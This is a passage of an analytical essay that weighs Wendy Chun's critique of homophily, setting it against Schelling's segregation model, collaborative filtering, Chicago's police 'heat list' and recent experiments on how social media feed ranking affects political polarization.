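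This is a good answer to anyone who thinks segregation will fade once prejudice does, but Schelling gave it too. He observed that complete segregation is stable because nobody wants to move first, and that ending the economic differences between the races might not undo the segregation they had caused. His model can therefore represent the effects of history if it starts from a segregated board. The *Parable* also has no lenders or laws. It attributes segregation to small individual biases, and its remedy is for individuals to correct them, so Chun's objection to Schelling applies to it too. She seems to like it for its moral, which is reasonable for a teaching tool but doesn't make it a better explanation of American cities.

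### Hate as love

Chun also claims that homophily disguises hate as love. She draws on the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed, who argues in *The Cultural Politics of Emotion* (2004) that white supremacists' love of their own kind rests on hatred of others. In Ahmed's account, hatred turns individuals into a threatening type and gives those who feel threatened a sense of being "we". Chun applies this to Schelling's households, which she says show their love of the same "by running away when others show up."

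Chun has a point about the arithmetic. For a household with eight neighbors, wanting at least three from its own group is the same as tolerating at most five from the other. The simulation runs the same way whether we call the rule love or hate, so calling it a preference for similar neighbors means choosing the kinder description.

The two rules differ only when a house is empty. In the earlier example, the X household moved out because an X neighbor had left, even though no O household had moved in. A household that only objected to having more than five O neighbors would have stayed. Chun describes people running away when others show up, which doesn't fit this case.

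Real people have other motives too. Schelling mentions people who don't mind the other group, or even prefer integration, but don't want to be in a minority. He also mentions professors who settle near other professors and hardly notice whom they have left behind. A black family might leave a white street because the neighbors who stay hate and threaten them. People can therefore leave a group without hating it, and Chun goes too far when she says that moving away reveals how far hatred "precedes homophily". Her claim is more plausible for white flight. Even there, some owners may have worried mainly about the price of their house, though if prices fell because other buyers avoided black neighbors, prejudice was still the underlying cause.

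"Queerying" combines "query" and "queer". Querying homophily means asking why it should be the default, and Chun suggests that ties could instead stand for conflict, or clusters for difference. Researchers have already done some of this, since the crimes that McPherson and colleagues discuss are ties of conflict. Queering homophily means valuing the discomfort of not fitting a norm. Chun takes this idea from Ahmed, who thinks such discomfort can lead people to live with a norm differently, without conforming to it or simply rejecting it. For friendships and neighborhoods, this would mean no longer treating ease among similar people as the sign of a good connection.

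The proposal doesn't specify who should be uncomfortable. The first black family on a white street usually has a harder time than its neighbors, and a policy that relied on discomfort could put most of it on that family. Chun is also undecided about how much contact she wants. She asks for engagement and even conflict in place of apathy, but a few pages later she hopes for "liveable forms of indifference", an idea she and her coauthors went on to develop as in/difference.

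## Whether platforms build segregated neighborhoods

Chun argues that social media and recommender systems sort their users by a rule similar to the one that moves households around the board in Schelling's model. On a platform, this sorting affects what real people see. Most platforms have too little data about a single user to predict what she will like from her own record, so they use the records of people who seem similar, whom Chun calls the user's network neighborhood. In Chun and Solomun's interview, Chun says that filling this neighborhood with people "like you" "makes segregation the default", and that "polarization is a technical goal not an error".

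The idea that platforms build segregated neighborhoods combines four claims that need different evidence: that feeds narrow what people see, that they sort people by race, that they polarize attitudes, and that companies intend the polarization.

### How a recommender finds neighbors

Collaborative filtering, a common method of recommendation, needs only a record of who liked what. Suppose A likes items 1, 2 and 3, B likes 1, 2 and 4, and C likes 5 and 6. A and B share two of the four items that either likes, an overlap of 50%, and neither shares anything with C. The system therefore offers item 4 to A and item 3 to B. If they like these items, both now like items 1 to 4, an overlap of 100%. The system never offers A items 5 or 6, because nobody who resembles A has liked them.

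Because the system doesn't offer A item 5, it gets no data on whether A would have loved it. How long this lasts depends on the design. Suppose a fourth user, D, likes items 3 and 5, and so shares one item with A. A system that uses all of A's neighbors will also offer A item 5, ranked below item 4, but one that uses only the closest neighbor won't. Designers can also mix in random items, and Chun notes in "Queerying Homophily" that they increasingly do.

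Kurgan and colleagues trace the "like" button to Lazarsfeld, who directed a radio research project from 1937 to 1948. His test audiences pressed "like" and "dislike" buttons to record their reactions. His collaborator, the philosopher Theodor Adorno, doubted that culture could be reduced to such a choice. The resemblance doesn't show that radio research influenced Facebook, but Adorno's doubt applies to both. A like button can't record the views of Hilltown's ambivalent residents, and a missing like can mean that someone dislikes an item, doesn't care about it or never saw it.

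It is doubtful whether any of this is homophily in the 1954 sense, which concerns friendships, since A and B have never met. A researcher studying friendships can check whether friends are similar and may find that they aren't. In a network neighborhood, the system links A to B because they are similar, so homophily is true by construction. The method assumes only that people who agree about some items tend to agree about others, not that they would enjoy each other's company.

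A and B may also differ in race, and A can have one set of neighbors for music and another for news. A black family shut out of a white street could not live there for some purposes and elsewhere for others. The comparison with segregated housing is more convincing when a platform recommends people, or when users' tastes indicate their race.

### Suggesting friends

Facebook suggests friends of friends, so it helps produce the triadic closure that researchers then observe on it. Kurgan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a model in which a setting called tolerance governs how likely links are to form between people with different values. A mixed network stays mixed if tolerance is high, but if tolerance is low, even a mixed network becomes segregated, and closure then adds links within the existing clusters.

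The model shows that the outcome depends on the setting, but it doesn't show which setting Facebook uses. The coauthors acknowledge that Facebook's algorithms are "still a black box". They also say that closure exacerbates the initial conditions, but it doesn't always. In the example school, friends of friends were a more mixed group than friends, so software that suggested friends of friends at random would tend to reduce the divide.

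Ranking can reverse this. Suppose the software fills each student's list with the people they are most likely to befriend, and judges this only by group. An X student is friends with 9 of the 799 other X students (1.1%) and 1 of the 200 Y students (0.5%), so every X student ranks above every Y student and the list is entirely X. By the same reasoning, Y students see only Y names. Prediction has then made segregation the default in the suggestions, even though the school still has half as many friendships between groups as chance would produce.

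The ranked lists would also hide the minority from four-fifths of the school. Y students would still fill 20% of the places on the lists, matching their share of the school, so a company that checked only how often minority users appeared would miss the problem. If Y students had fewer friends than X students, they would appear less often even in random suggestions of friends of friends, since each friendship is a route onto someone else's list. We can't tell from this arithmetic how closely a real platform resembles either design.

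### Predictions that come true

Chun calls networks performative, meaning that a description or model can help bring about what it describes. She draws partly on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that gender exists only through acts that people keep repeating. Chun thinks network ties also depend on repeated acts, so people could repeat different acts instead.

In 1948, Merton described a related process, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the definition that Kurgan and colleagues quote, it begins with "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. For example, white union members excluded black workers as likely strikebreakers, which gave them more reason to take jobs during strikes. In an interview with The New Inquiry, Chun gives the example of a lender that judges an applicant by people "like" her. If the lender charges her a higher rate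 and she defaults because of it, the prediction is self-fulfilling. The case of A and item 5 is slightly different because nothing has made A dislike the item, but the evidence that A would like it never appears.

Chun's main example is the Chicago police "heat list", officially the Strategic Subjects List. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated its first version, which named 426 people in March 2013. The model estimated a person's risk of being murdered from the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with them and the number who had been arrested with one of their co-arrestees. The police then used their own judgment to settle the final list.

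Over the next year, listed people were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on the list. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among listed people and five among the matched people. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed, or on the city's homicide rate.

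Listed people had more contact with the police, but this did not account for the extra arrests. The evaluators attribute them to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting, an explanation that came from the police. Some of those arrests may have been correct. Chun suggests that the list may also have led to more homicides, because people the police visited feared their neighbors would take them for informers. The evaluators found no sign of a violent backlash, though they could not rule one out.

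The model predicted who would be killed, but the police used it to decide whom to suspect, so this is not quite a self-fulfilling prophecy. A self-fulfilling loop could have developed later. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) shows that later versions predicted who would shoot or be shot and counted earlier arrests for violence, so an arrest that resulted from the list could raise a person's score.

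By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people, including everyone with an arrest in the four years before the calculation. Someone who had been shot but never arrested had no score. The inspector general judged the scores unreliable, partly because the police had not updated them for nearly two and a half years, and objected that they treated arrests as proof of guilt. The police ended the program on November 1, 2019.

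Chun would like people to use predictions the way they use climate models, as warnings of a future to prevent. But this does little good without a plan for acting on the warnings. The heat list was supposed to work this way, since commanders were meant to keep listed people from being shot. They received almost no guidance on how to do it, and most just told officers to make contact with the people listed.

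### Sorting by race without recording it

A system can sort people by race without data on anyone's race if it has good proxies, which are traits correlated with race. Suppose 60% of the school's Y students like a certain band, but only 10% of X students do. The band then has 120 Y fans and 80 X fans, so 60% of its fans are Y, compared with 20% of the school. If a second band is equally popular in each group, and liking one band is unrelated to liking the other within each group, 72 Y students and 8 X students will like both. An advertiser who targets fans of both bands will reach an audience that is 90% Y. A lender who rejects fans of both will turn away 36% of Y students and 1% of X students.

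The heat list used a proxy of this kind. Its model did not include race as an input, but 77% of the people on the list were black. The share was about the same among all 17,754 arrestees with a link to a homicide victim, so the list seems to have reproduced a racial imbalance already in the arrest records. This supports Chun's view that results still reflect race after it is removed from the data.

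The evidence in this section doesn't show that social media feeds sort people by race. The experiments described below classified users and posts by politics, not race. Wimmer and Lewis measured race, but they analyzed students' friendships, not what Facebook suggested to them, so their study can't separate the platform's influence from the college's.

Audits could help show whether platforms build segregated neighborhoods. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a method for comparing how often political, toxic or ideologically skewed posts appear in the ranked "For You" and chronological "Following" feeds of accounts on X. A similar audit could record the race of the people shown in each feed, or compare accounts that differ only in signs of their owner's race.

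### What feeds do to political views

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's ranking on real users in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed.

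The algorithm made Democrats' feeds slightly more mixed. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts in their algorithmic feed and 5.4% in their chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. However, the algorithm gave both groups more posts from activists on their own side. Democrats' feeds were lopsided even in chronological order, presumably because of the accounts they had chosen to follow.

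But the algorithm also affected whom people followed. Among users who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The views of those who switched also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to.

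Neither switch changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm widened the distance between the parties' views without making them dislike each other more.

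These results also help explain earlier experiments, published in 2023, that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. The researchers gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and reduced what others saw from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably reduced polarization. Switching an algorithm off can't undo what it did earlier, so the experiments don't show that feeds have little political effect, although many people took them as evidence of this.

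Changing the ranking itself has slightly reduced affective polarization. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their usual feeds or to one of five redesigns, which a browser extension applied from September 2024 to February 2025. On average, the redesigns lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties, on a 100-degree scale, shrank by 1.5 degrees. An earlier experiment that moved hostile political posts down users' X feeds found a reduction of 2.1 degrees.

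For comparison, American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted the design itself. The experiment shows that ranking can influence polarization, but not that it caused much of the four-decade rise.

Even when people hear mainly from their own side, the effect may depend on how they interact. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a British experiment in which people discussed immigration over Zoom. People in like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile. This is good evidence for the danger of echo chambers, but the participants were in a moderated conversation, which is very different from scrolling past strangers'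 posts.

### A goal or an error?

Whether polarization is a goal depends on what Chun means by it. She compares it to magnetizing iron filings, which gather in clusters at two poles. Recommender systems do aim at polarization if it means grouping users who respond alike, as with A and B. But if it means hostility between political camps, her claim is about what companies want, and showing that their software forms clusters can't establish that.

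Platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that posts hostile to the other side attract more engagement. A company that cares only about engagement could therefore spread hostility as a side effect, though it would be responsible for continuing once it knew. Hostility is also not always necessary for business, since the redesigned feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32.

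The magnet comparison also points to a different cause of polarization from the one Chun usually emphasizes. She describes people who repel one another but stay together because they hate the same outsiders. She also cites the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, who said the feed became more toxic when it concentrated on friends and family. On this account, polarization comes from people's fixation on their opponents, which a sealed neighborhood would prevent.

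*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) simulates people who can move away from views they encounter in the opposing camp. Polarization in the simulation can then grow through contact between camps as well as through isolation. If people do react this way, showing them more of the other side could increase polarization, but the paper acknowledges that controlled experiments have found little evidence of such shifts.

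### Redesigning the neighborhood

Chun suggests that on platforms, too, ties could represent conflict and clusters could represent difference. She also asks what would happen if search engines favored the most diverse results over the most popular. Kurgan and colleagues similarly want algorithms with "higher tolerances". In the small example, a conflict tie between A and C would lead the system to offer A items 5 and 6. Chun offers these ideas as questions and does not say how a platform would choose among the many people who differ from a given user.

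Stray and colleagues tested five feeds. The one closest to a search engine that favors diversity added posts from 95 news organizations of varied politics. It lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but users did not become better informed and reported worse experiences on the platforms. Another feed replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, such as posts in which liberals took conservative positions. It also worsened users' experiences, and its effect on polarization was not statistically significant. A third feed chose political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and its effect on polarization was not statistically significant either.

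The two remaining feeds promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. One also demoted insults and outrage, and only that feed significantly reduced polarization, by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two feeds could be due to chance. But together with the 2023 finding that reducing like-minded sources did not help, this result suggests that platforms may reduce polarization more by showing fewer hostile posts than by cutting like-minded content.

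None of these feeds tried the most distinctive part of Chun's proposal, which is to connect people because they disagree. She values discomfort, so she might accept the worse experiences that some users reported. But online, as on a white street, minorities could bear most of the discomfort.
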